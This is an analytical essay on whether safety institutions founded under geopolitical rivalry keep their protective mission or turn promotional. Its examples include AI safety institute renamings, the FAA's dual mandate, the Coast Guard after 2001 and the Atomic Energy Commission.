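# Whether safety institutions created under geopolitical threat stay safety-focused

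## What counts as a safety body changing its purpose

Governments often create protective bodies during a security crisis or a contest with a rival state. In 1946 the US Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and in later decades the United States and its allies set up export control offices, biological security programmes and computer security agencies. Since 2023 several governments have added AI safety institutes. These study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and some do pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. A body's founding crisis is the event or rivalry that its creators gave as their reason for acting.

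The question is whether these bodies keep working to prevent harm, or whether the rivalry that led to their creation later turns them toward promoting the technology their founders wanted them to guard against. Legislators who fear a rival will grant money and powers they would otherwise refuse, but they also want their country to win, and the dangerous technology is usually one of the ways to win. Appeals to national security can therefore strengthen a safety body or defeat a safety rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives examples of AI companies making such appeals against safety rules. OpenAI argued that regulation by individual US states could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly on national security grounds.

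Both motives can appear in the same document. The American AI institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency. In November 2026, its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed the institute's tasks, which included evaluating AI systems for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

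### Protective and promotional missions

A protective mission means preventing harm from a technology, whether through accident, misuse, loss of control or transfer to an adversary. A promotional mission means advancing a technology's development, adoption, sale or military use.

Export control is protective work, though it is an awkward case. An official who blocks a shipment of machine tools does not make the tools safer, and the official's own government may want the same tools for its weapons. But the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from people who would do harm with it, and doing this well costs domestic sellers money. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) draws a similar boundary for AI. It defines AI security to include safeguarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and containing AI agents that may be malicious.

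Under this definition, a body concerned only with adversaries still counts as protective, even though denying technology to a rival is also a way of winning. It therefore matters which harms a body covers, as well as whether it covers any.

Some bodies have a dual mandate, a legal duty both to protect against a technology and to promote it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had one for 38 years. Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that Congress charged the agency in 1958 with regulating air commerce for safety and encouraging civil aeronautics. After ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996, critics asked whether the agency had let cost-cutting affect safety. The transport secretary, Federico Peña, asked for a charter with safety as its only primary mission. A sponsor of the resulting bill used the phrase "dual and dueling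 missions" in the Congressional Record, and Congress titled one section of the 1996 act "Elimination of dual mandate". The FAA's mandate covered a civil industry, so a promotional duty can exist without a foreign rival to explain it.

### Five indicators, and how each can mislead

Political scientists have names for the slow ways institutions change, such as drift and conversion. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that the field lacked clear observable signs for telling these processes apart. For a safety body, reasonable places to look for such signs are its name, legal mandate, funding, staff and powers, and published work.

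A change of name is the easiest sign to check and probably the least reliable. In *What's in a name?*, Yesilkagit, Bezes and Fleischer (2022) gathered more than 17,000 observations on units inside German, Dutch and French ministries between 1980 and 2013. Overall, changes of government and governments' ideological positions affected whether units were renamed, though the pattern varied by country. A new name is therefore some evidence of what a government wants, but weaker evidence of what the staff do.

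The US AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice, and the second renaming is much weaker evidence of a changed purpose than the first. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The word "innovation" looks promotional, and SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reported that the department had also adjusted the centre's priorities. But MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from an advocacy group, described the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The later change to CAISSI came after the whole federal government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The opening sentence of the institute's mandate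 is the same as the one NIST (2025) published for CAISI, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the announcement put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its mission. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about the Chinese word that covers both "safety" and "security", uses the institute to show that the two English words differ in meaning.

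A safety body's legal mandate is harder to change than its name, at least when a statute establishes the body and sets its duties, because ministers or a president cannot change the statute alone. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) gives two reasons why such bodies should be harder to abolish. Opponents need a legislative vote, not just an executive order, and the body has had the chance to win allies on the committees that authorise and fund it.

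But an agency's practice can change while the text of its mandate stays the same. Nobody could tell from the 1958 act which half of its duty the FAA was putting first in any given year. The central claim of Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) is that agencies with several goals "will systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure" when those goals conflict with measurable ones (quoted in Government Executive, *When Goals Collide*, 2008). Officials can count reactors built or licences issued more easily than disasters that did not happen.

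Funding is easy to misread, although it looks more objective. Suppose a government has a protective office and a promotional office, and prices rise by 3% a year for ten years.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 10, in year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective office | 100 | 130 | 97 |
| Promotional office | 50 | 150 | 112 |
| Protective money per unit of promotional money | 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The protective office's budget has grown by 30% over ten years, but 3% annual inflation has raised prices by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), so its budget has fallen by about 3% in real terms. A minister could still truthfully announce the 30% increase. The promotional office's budget has more than doubled in real terms. The government used to spend twice as much on protection as on promotion, and it now spends about 13% less on protection than on promotion.

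Even these corrected figures are incomplete. Much of a safety office's budget goes on specialists, and if their pay rose by 5% a year instead of 3%, the real fall would be about 20%. An office with flat real funding and twice as many laboratories to inspect also has half as much for each. The ratio measures the government's priorities rather than the work of the protective office, whose staff could be doing exactly what they did in year 0. Conversely, a budget can grow substantially while managers move money from accident prevention to comparing the home industry with its rivals, all under a heading such as "evaluation".

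Staff and powers determine whether a body can act on its mandate. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, separates a president's control over an agency from the agency's capacity, which depends on a well-managed team with experience in both the subject and policymaking. Headcount doesn't measure this capacity, because a body that replaces ten virologists with ten trade specialists has the same number of staff but can no longer do the same job. Similarly, a right to inspect achieves little if nobody uses it. A body without compulsory powers depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. CAISSI, for instance, works with AI developers through voluntary agreements.

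Published work is the closest thing to direct evidence of what a body does, but one publication can serve two purposes. NIST's list of CAISI's recent output includes draft guidance on evaluating "uplift" (how much an AI system adds to what its user could already do), advice on preparing for incidents, and evaluations of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. An evaluation of a Chinese model may warn users about hidden backdoors or measure a rival's progress, and often it does both. NIST's wider AI news is similarly mixed, with a consortium for "AI innovation and adoption" whose task groups work on measurement and evaluation. If a body moves its most serious testing into classified channels, its public output also shrinks, even though its protective work may be growing.

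### Five outcomes

Read together, the indicators should place a body in one of five conditions, or occasionally in two at once:

- Mission held: the body keeps its protective mandate, covers roughly the harms it covered at the start, and has the means to act on them.
- Narrowing: the body stays protective but covers fewer harms, usually those tied to adversaries or crime.
- Conversion: the body keeps its structure, but its government puts it to a promotional purpose.
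- Hollowing out: the body keeps its protective mandate but loses the staff, money, powers or independence to carry it out.
- Separation: the government splits one body's protective and promotional missions between two.

Conversion happens when a promotional task determines what most of a safety body's staff work on. Adding a promotional line to a protective mandate is not enough, although it creates a dual mandate if the line has legal force. Separating the two missions does not guarantee success. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* found that splitting conflicting missions inside an organisation can lead to neglected goals or failures of coordination, and two separate bodies could plausibly have the same problems.

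All of this assumes that one can tell whether a body is still the same body. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ended if its former staff carry on the same functions under a new legal entity. Lewis's history of US agencies includes the National Biological Service, which stopped being a separate agency in the 1990s, while most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Someone counting legal entities would record that the agency ended, but for a question about missions it makes more sense to follow the functions.

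Treating narrowing and hollowing out as milder forms of promotion would be a mistake because it would settle the question by definition. If every departure from a broad safety mission counted as promotion, rivalry would seem to corrupt almost every safety body it affected.

A safety body whose mandate narrows still prevents harm. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the UK institute's mandate as moving from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns, and counts this as a loss because civil society's concerns fell out of scope. People who cared about those harms have a real complaint, but a body that tests whether a model can help a criminal break into a hospital network is not promoting the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural testing can prove about AI models, treats the British and American renamings as part of one movement away from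 checking for catastrophic risk before release, while granting that each had its own cause. That may accurately describe the institutes' public emphasis, but it doesn't establish whether either took up promotional work.

A safety body can also be hollowed out. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) use the title phrase for a president's undermining of an agency's ability to carry out its statutory tasks, through methods such as leaving posts empty, moving resources elsewhere, sidelining experts and damaging the agency's reputation. Their examples go back to Nixon and Reagan, and hostility to regulation can explain much of this without any foreign rival. Developers may benefit when their overseer is too weak to act, so hollowing out can look like promotion from the outside. However, money and staff can revive a hollowed-out body, whereas a converted one would use them to promote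 the technology faster.

### The limits of a few famous cases

The atomic, export control, biological, computer security and AI bodies are a handful of cases, mostly American, and were not chosen at random. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how such a selection can mislead. Scholars had seen that the governments of a few fast-growing economies all kept labour unions weak, and concluded that weak unions help growth. The pattern seemed to hold among East Asian countries, where labour repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across a much larger set of developing countries, it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative.

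The East Asian result matters most here because those scholars chose cases by region, not by growth. Growth in the region was unusually high, so this had much the same effect as choosing high-growth cases. Picking American safety bodies could similarly favor cases where the purpose changed, if American politics makes agencies unusually easy to redirect. There is some reason to worry about this. Lewis found that turnover in Congress and the White House was a primary cause of agency terminations, whereas Greasley and Hanretty (2016) found that partisan change did not affect the risk of termination for British arm's-length agencies.

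Focusing on well-known bodies can also bias the results. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with a lot of media attention. Well-known bodies may therefore fare differently from obscure ones. Some are also well known because of a scandal, so focusing on them would make failure look more common than it is.

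Looking only at bodies that survived biases the findings in the other direction. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman made US agencies look nearly immortal, but as Lewis points out, it left out those that both appeared and vanished between 1923 and 1973. Lewis counted all agencies created from 1946 onward, excluding a few categories, and found that 251 of 426 had ended by 1997. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, add that studying every surviving case does not remove the bias if the cause under study also affects which cases survive. Rivalry could easily affect which safety bodies survive. A safety office that obstructed a weapons programme and closed after two years would leave few records and attract few historians.

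It is hard to say which of these distortions is larger. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, warn that selection bias should concern even researchers who don't want to generalise, though they also think critics of case studies sometimes get lost in disputes about what the outcome is and what the right comparison is. Geddes also leaves room for explaining differences among the chosen cases. One can compare a single body before and after a rivalry intensified, or two bodies with different mandates under the same rivalry. But one cannot use five families of cases to estimate rates, such as the share of all safety bodies that end up promoting what they guard against.

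## Why rivalry might redirect a safety body, and why it might protect one

Five families of agencies can still help to tell explanations apart if the explanations differ on when a body's purpose should change and in which direction. Several of the best-known explanations do not require a foreign rival. Where one of them fits a case as well as rivalry does, the case is weak evidence about rivalry.

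### Explanations that need no rival

Officials can lose sight of a purpose by doing their jobs properly. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, called this the displacement of goals. An office needs reliable staff, so it promotes people for following rules, and over the years they come to care more about the rules than about what the rules were for. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship papers because he had not lived in the country for five continuous years. He had been in Antarctica with an American expedition, at a base called Little America, and the officials did not think they could assume the base was American soil.

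A safety body with this problem would complete its checklists but miss the hazard, failing at protection without turning to promotion. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes a process that could lead to promotion. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal development agency, needed local support, so it let established farm organisations run its agricultural programme. They gave their support but gained a say in its policy, and the Authority ended up siding with them against other New Deal agencies.

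In theories of regulatory capture, the pressure comes from outside the agency. Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes a life cycle in which public anger creates a commission, the public loses interest, and eventually only the regulated firms are still paying attention. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that firms often wanted the regulation themselves, and that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

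One of Stigler's examples is the limits on the size and weight of lorries, which every American state had by the early 1930s. The limits had a legitimate protective purpose, because heavy lorries damage roads, and states with better roads allowed heavier lorries. But limits were also stricter where railway hauls were short, because lorries were taking business from the railways there. These two factors and the number of lorries on farms accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheeled lorries. The same rule served both protection and commercial advantage, and nobody could have separated the two by reading it.

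Stigler also discussed quotas on imported oil, which supporters justified on national security grounds as a way to keep up domestic supply in case of war. The quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. A tariff would have served the same purpose more cheaply, with the profits going to the Treasury. Stigler argued that quotas were chosen because refiners wanted a benefit they would not have to share with new competitors. So an industry that profits from a foreign threat could redirect an agency in much the same way as officials who sincerely fear the threat.

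Capture theory has its own problems. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and that most of its evidence is about prices and market entry rather than safety. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Sam Peltzman's milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), seems easier to defend. A rule can improve safety on balance and still favour large firms, because they can more easily bear the fixed costs of compliance. American drug approval is one example. On this view, an agency could keep its protective mission while helping established companies, and critics could mistake the help for conversion.

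Other theories cover slow institutional change in general. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen distinguished several kinds. Drift happens when rules stay the same while circumstances change, as when a mandate covers one generation of a technology and not the next. In layering, legislators add new duties to old ones. Conversion, in their sense, means using existing rules for any new goal, not only a promotional one. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Thelen described when to expect each. When officials have wide discretion, drift is likely if defenders can block formal changes, and conversion is likely if defenders are weak. A safety body with a vague mandate and no statutory footing would therefore be easy to convert, whether its new leaders cared about a rival, a budget deficit or something else.

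A safety body that looks hollowed out ten years after its founding may have been weak from the start. Terry Moe argued in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) that an agency's opponents help write its founding law and use it to burden the agency. Its supporters also limit its discretion, because they expect the other side to control it one day. Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (1999) applied this kind of reasoning to American national security agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency. Few interest groups cared about the design of these agencies, so existing departments and military services with power to lose had the most influence.

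In other cases an agency starts strong and its opponents take it over later. *Administrative Sabotage* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was returning an average of $43 million a week to consumers within five years. When its director resigned in late 2017, President Trump installed his budget director, Mick Mulvaney. No foreign rival was involved, and an election and a resignation determined the timing of the change.

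### Security claims can point either way

Rivalry matters directly in the theory of securitisation. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde treated security as a speaker's claim that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or some other valued thing. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or suspending normal procedure.

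But the theory does not specify which exceptional measures will follow. The claim that a pathogen could kill millions supports stricter containment, while the claim that a rival will master it first supports a larger laboratory programme. Exceptional measures do seem to favour the executive. Rana (2012), in *Who Decides on Security?*, found that US security arrangements had drifted overwhelmingly towards executive power despite more than sixty years of attempted reform. A safety body that gains its powers through a security claim may therefore depend heavily on what the president or prime minister of the day wants.

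The theories differ enough in their predictions to be worth comparing with a dated record:

| Explanation | When the change should come | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal displacement | Gradually, as staff build careers and alliances | Toward routine, or toward the aims of allies |
| Capture | As the public loses interest, or as firms gain more from influence | Toward the regulated firms, sometimes against their competitors |
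| Drift | When the technology changes and the mandate does not | Toward covering fewer harms, without anyone deciding it |
| Conversion | Soon after new leaders take over a loosely defined body | Wherever the new leaders want |
| Weak design | At the founding | No later turn, only low capacity throughout |
| Securitisation | Soon after leaders declare a threat | Toward containing the technology or toward winning with it |

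Rivalry is most convincing as an explanation when a safety body's work changes soon after the rivalry intensifies, no new government has just taken office, and the regulated firms have little to gain. Few real cases will meet all three conditions, because governments often change during long rivalries, and arms manufacturers and technology companies usually have something to gain from rivalry.

### One agency, two tasks

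Even if a rivalry makes a government care more about a technology, protection would not necessarily suffer, since the government might spend more on everything. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model of employees with several duties that helps with this question. The version below is simplified and uses invented numbers.

Suppose an agency puts effort *p* into protection and *q* into promotion. Its political overseers reward it with money or status, at a rate of *a* per unit of protection and *b* per unit of promotion. The total burden of its effort is (p² + q²)/2 + kpq, where *k* measures how far the tasks compete. The tasks don't interfere when *k* is zero, and they need nearly the same people and hours when *k* is close to one.

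The agency picks *p* and *q* to make ap + bq − (p² + q²)/2 − kpq as large as possible. It adds effort to each task until another unit costs as much as it earns, which gives two conditions, a = p + kq and b = q + kp. Solving them gives:

p = (a − kb)/(1 − k²)

q = (b − ka)/(1 − k²)

The formulas hold as long as neither answer is negative. With k = 0.5:

| | a | b | p (protection) | q (promotion) |
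|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rivalry | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the reward for promotion doubles | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both rewards double | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Protection's reward doubles, promotion's quadruples | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If the rivalry raises only the reward for promotion, protective effort falls by a third, even though its own reward and the mandate are unchanged. If both rewards double, protective effort doubles and promotion stays at zero. So whether rivalry increases or reduces protective effort depends on which reward it raises, and by how much. In the last row, protection falls from all of the agency's work to half of it, yet the agency does a third more protective work than before, which would make a real agency in that position hard to judge.

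The result also depends on the tasks competing. Engineers who design reactors learn how reactors fail, and people who write attack software may be good at finding holes in defences. When tasks complement each other in this way, *k* is negative in the model. With k = −0.5, raising *b* from 0.5 to 1 (with *a* still at 1) increases protective effort from 1.67 to 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for complementary tasks, where rewarding one helps the other.

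Their main interest was measurement. They discuss the worry that paying teachers by test results will lead them to drill basic skills and neglect creative thinking, which tests do not capture. If we ignore risk and keep the notation above, the best reward for a measurable task is its value minus *k* times the value of the unmeasurable one. Suppose that overseers can measure promotion but not protection, and that *k* is 0.5. If another unit of protection is worth more than twice as much as another of promotion, the overseers should penalise promotion. This assumes that staff will do some protective work without a reward, which is realistic for many safety bodies. The result also suggests why a rival could be harmful even when leaders value safety. A rival makes promotion easier to measure, since officials can count the other side's reactors or missiles.

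Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Coordination problems aside, that supports splitting up a body with a dual mandate. But the two mandates don't match this division exactly, because some protective work, such as blocking shipments or completing inspections, is easy to count. A purely protective body could still favour that work and neglect accident research.

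Unlike the employees in the model, agencies answer to several masters at once. A president may reward promotion while a congressional committee rewards protection, and the agency's staff may ignore both for a while. The model is best used to check loose reasoning about rivalry, not to predict what a particular agency will do.

### The Coast Guard after September 2001

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a useful test of what a security crisis does to agencies' older duties. Congress created it in 2002, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, by combining 22 bureaus, the largest being the Coast Guard. The crisis was terrorism, not rivalry with another state. The duties at risk were mostly protective, as was much of the work that displaced them.

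President George W. Bush first opposed a new homeland security department, then proposed one larger than anyone else had suggested. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argued that Bush changed course partly to avoid losing a fight in Congress. But they put more weight on domestic aims unrelated to terrorism, which the crisis gave him an opportunity to pursue. The plan gave existing agencies new security duties without additional budgets, which forced them to take resources from their older work. In their view, homeland security suffered too.

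Cuéllar (2007), in *Running Aground*, developed the argument for the Coast Guard, which polices fisheries, inspects ships and limits oil spills as well as guarding ports. Openly weakening popular safety rules is politically costly, and a reorganisation attracts less attention. In the two years before the attacks, work outside homeland security took up 62% of the service's operating hours on average. Then, in the year to March 2003, its boats, cutters and aircraft spent:

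- a third fewer hours protecting marine life than in the previous reporting period;
- 43% fewer on marine safety;
- 64% fewer on protecting the marine environment.

By 2005, hours spent on security work had risen 1,200% from before the attacks. Annual spending on environmental protection had fallen from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million.

Members of Congress from both parties foresaw the danger. A House committee voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department. When this failed, legislators wrote safeguards for its older duties into the founding act. Counsel Stack's text of *Preserving Coast Guard mission performance* lists six "non-homeland security missions", including search and rescue, marine safety and ice operations. Cuéllar complained that the act as a whole still let the department's leaders shift the service toward security. Under *6 U.S.C. § 468*, the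 same section as amended up to December 2025, none of the conditions apply when the Coast Guard operates as part of the Navy. Congress also ended some of the monitoring in 2014. According to the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *DHS OIG Mandates Revision Act of 2014*, the bill removed three annual reports by the department's inspector general, including reviews of Coast Guard programmes.

There is fairly good evidence that the older duties suffered, but weaker evidence that the department's design was the cause, mainly because of timing. The large falls in hours came before the move to DHS was complete, as Cuéllar acknowledges. The Coast Guard had taken on new duties within days of the attacks, and with a fixed number of boats it would have had to take hours from other work under almost any president. Cuéllar responds that the reorganisation made an emergency shift permanent, and the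 continued low spending on environmental protection is consistent with that.

It is also hard to infer Bush's intentions from the results. The White House did insist that the merger cost nothing extra, and it created special offices in the department for narcotics enforcement and privacy but none for environmental or safety work. Cuéllar also counted the Coast Guard's new safety and environmental rules, which averaged about 3.8 a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration, 2.6 in Bush's first two years, and about 2 inside DHS. This suggests that the change of government had an effect before the reorganisation did, though the difference is only a rule or two a year.

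In the department's defence, the Coast Guard's total budget later grew, some of the lost hours came back and the service met some of its safety targets. Cuéllar replied that the recovery figures covered only a few programmes, and that one target, the share of boarded fishing vessels that obeyed the rules, was nearly meaningless. The Coast Guard chose which vessels to board, so measured compliance could rise even as it boarded fewer vessels and more crews broke the rules. That criticism seems right about fisheries, but government auditors considered the marine safety measures sound, and in 2005, while part of DHS, the Coast Guard rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans by Hurricane Katrina. Search and rescue does not seem to have suffered as environmental work did.

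Other critics blamed Congress for the department's troubles. O'Hara, Murphy and colleagues (2015) argued in *Turf Wars* that divided committee jurisdiction over DHS compromised security and left the department's leaders less time to do their jobs. A Mercatus Center policy comment argued similarly that overlapping oversight of the federal disaster agency had changed Congress's influence. Both problems could arise even if the president had no hidden domestic agenda.

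The Coast Guard's experience fits narrowing much better than conversion. One kind of protection crowded out another, roughly as we would expect from the two-task model when duties need the same boats, and nobody asked the Coast Guard to promote shipping or fishing.

### How a threat could protect a safety body

Rivalry might instead protect a safety body. In Bernstein's life cycle, a body created because of an accident loses support as people forget the accident, while the firms it regulates stay interested. A rival state is harder to forget because it keeps testing weapons, stealing designs and publishing results, and each incident gives legislators a new reason to fund whoever is supposed to guard against it. A long rivalry could therefore sustain funding for decades, whereas a purely civilian body would have to win its funding again every year.

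Rivalry also makes support from both parties more likely, because each would be reluctant to look careless about an enemy. A body that both parties associate with national defence is less exposed to the political turnover that Lewis linked to agency terminations. A minister who wanted to close it as a burden on industry would have to answer the charge that closing it would help the enemy.

Access to secrets may be the strongest part of the case that rivalry can help a safety body. An inspector must know something about bombs to judge whether a published design would help somebody build one. Intelligence agencies learn which laboratories a rival is trying to penetrate, and they share this only with people they trust. Merton observed that companies also have secrets, including technical processes and production plans. They may be more willing to show these to an office with secure rooms and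 cleared staff. But secrecy also makes the work harder for outsiders to check. Merton noted that bureaucracies defend secrecy as protection against hostile foreign groups, and a safety body could use the same defence to hide its failures or a change of purpose.

Finally, a threat can raise the reward for protection, which is *a* in the model. Leaders who fear theft or sabotage want locks, inspections and controls. Securitisation also makes exceptional measures possible, which can include closing a dangerous facility over its owner's objections. If both rewards start at 1 and the rivalry doubles only the reward for protection, protective effort rises from 0.67 to 2 and promotional effort falls to zero.

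The best example in Cuéllar's work is the US Public Health Service. In the 1930s it was part of the Treasury, where health was among the lowest priorities, and a hostile coalition in Congress was blocking Franklin Roosevelt's efforts to strengthen it. Roosevelt moved it into a new Federal Security Agency, which was more sympathetic to its health work, so public health gained from a security label that had little to do with medicine. Cuéllar's law review history of the Federal Security Agency connects the agency's creation with the slogan "To Strengthen the Arms of Democracy" and traces how the scope of "security" broadened.

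Even so, Roosevelt's reorganisation was the same kind of manoeuvre that Bush later used. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast describe both reorganisations as presidents' attempts to increase their control over administration, though Roosevelt wanted stronger public health and, on their account, Bush wanted less regulation. The government also used the agency's security label for weapons research. In 1942 it placed the War Research Service, which began the American biological weapons programme, inside the Federal Security Agency.

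If a threat protects safety bodies, their protective work should grow when the rivalry intensifies and shrink when it relaxes. It should also hold up best in the parts closest to the enemy. The Coast Guard's experience only partly supports this. It has attracted billions of dollars for modernisation, and McNeil (2026) discussed the use of that money in testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Effective Use of Billions in Funding*. New ships and aircraft can serve fisheries and rescue work as well as port security, but money for equipment does not determine how crews spend their hours.

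Security funding does not always last, either. The president's budget request for 2011 proposed cuts to the Coast Guard's maritime security and counterterrorism teams, less than ten years after the attacks that had made such work a priority. In *Reject Coast Guard's Maritime Security and Counterterrorism Mission Budget Cuts*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged Congress to refuse the cuts. It wanted at least twelve maritime security teams and one response team, and argued that the Coast Guard already struggled to meet wartime demands.

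## Atomic energy agencies, from 1946 to today

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was making weapons before it had any commercial reactors to regulate. Congress created it in 1946, as relations with the Soviet Union were breaking down, and gave its five civilian commissioners a near-monopoly on atomic technology. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made every peaceful use subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The AEC's protective mission consisted mostly of keeping designs and materials away from other countries, and the commissioners' other main job was to keep producing bombs.

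Congress did not make the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for reactor safety until 1954, and the same act made it responsible for promoting reactors. The AEC was therefore never a pure safety body that rivalry later corrupted.

### The 1954 Act and the "nuclear power race"

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the 1954 Act to the same Cold War reasoning that had kept private companies out in 1946. Forecasts of energy demand gave no urgent reason to build reactors, but officials worried that Britain, and especially the Soviet Union, would build them first. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift toward the Soviet Union if it won.

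The new act required the AEC to promote "widespread participation in the development and utilization" of civilian nuclear power. It also let the agency set standards "to protect health or to minimize danger to life or property". Congress kept defence as the paramount objective, so one agency now had to make weapons, promote commercial reactors and protect people from those reactors.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is some of the best evidence that rivalry can create a promotional mission, partly because industry had limited enthusiasm for nuclear power. Reactor manufacturers wanted technical data and export markets, but most utilities held back, and a 1957 management symposium concluded that quick profits were unlikely for a decade. Industry capture is therefore a poor explanation for the act. A change of government is harder to rule out as a cause, because Eisenhower had taken office in January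 1953. But the Democrats on Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), wanted to move faster than his administration did. In 1956 two of them proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and supporters argued that the country was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The bill failed narrowly, but it increased the pressure on the AEC to show results.

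### How the AEC handled both duties

AEC officials cared about safety, if only because an accident could have destroyed the industry, but they also worried about scaring off investors. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The licensing system reflected both concerns. To get a construction permit, a company had to give only "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. It could settle the remaining safety questions during construction, before applying for an operating licence. Walker and Wellock report that AEC officials knew this approach was debatable but saw no alternative, because reactors were still poorly understood and the government wanted them quickly.

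The first big test came in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor (one that produces more fuel than it uses) on Lake Erie. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the AEC's panel of outside experts, had reservations. The AEC granted the permit anyway and at first kept the panel's letter from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by making the ACRS a statutory body and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications. Unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

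Accident studies show more directly how the AEC treated unwelcome information. Private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage from a reactor accident, so Congress considered having the government cover more. The AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory how bad an accident could be. The laboratory's report, WASH-740, came out in March 1957. In its worst case, an accident at a reactor about 30 miles from a large city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The report's authors thought such an accident extremely unlikely.

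Later that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for one accident to $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case damage. Congress gave two reasons for the act, protecting the public and encouraging the industry, and it did some of both. Victims would have been guaranteed some money that a bankrupt utility could not have paid, but they would have borne most of the losses from a very large accident.

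By 1964 utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study. The laboratory's staff estimated that an accident could kill up to 45,000 people if the containment building failed. The AEC told the Joint Committee in general terms that an accident could be worse than the 1957 report had suggested, but it never published the update. It released the working papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. AEC officials had a reasonable scientific objection to publishing, because nobody could yet credibly estimate the probability of the worst case and the number would have frightened people without informing them. But the same objection applied to the 1957 report, which the AEC did publish. The officials also worried about public opinion, and an agency without a duty to promote reactors would have had less reason to worry about it.

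By the late 1960s the regulatory staff were badly overstretched. Between 1965 and 1970 their number grew by about 50% while their licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had more than four times as much work. Regulators were a minority of the AEC throughout. When the AEC closed, roughly 2,000 of its employees went to the new regulator and about 6,000 to the new research agency, which suggests that regulators were perhaps a quarter of the federal staff. Their share of the budget was much smaller, because most of the budget went to contractors running laboratories and weapons plants.

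In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. A new law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to weigh environmental damage in their decisions. The AEC had told its licensing boards that they need not consider such damage unless somebody at the hearing raised it. It also barred issues other than radiation, such as hot water discharged into rivers, from hearings announced before March 1971. The judges wrote that this made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC had argued that longer reviews would delay power plants the country needed. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal and told industry leaders that it was not the AEC's job to fight their political battles.

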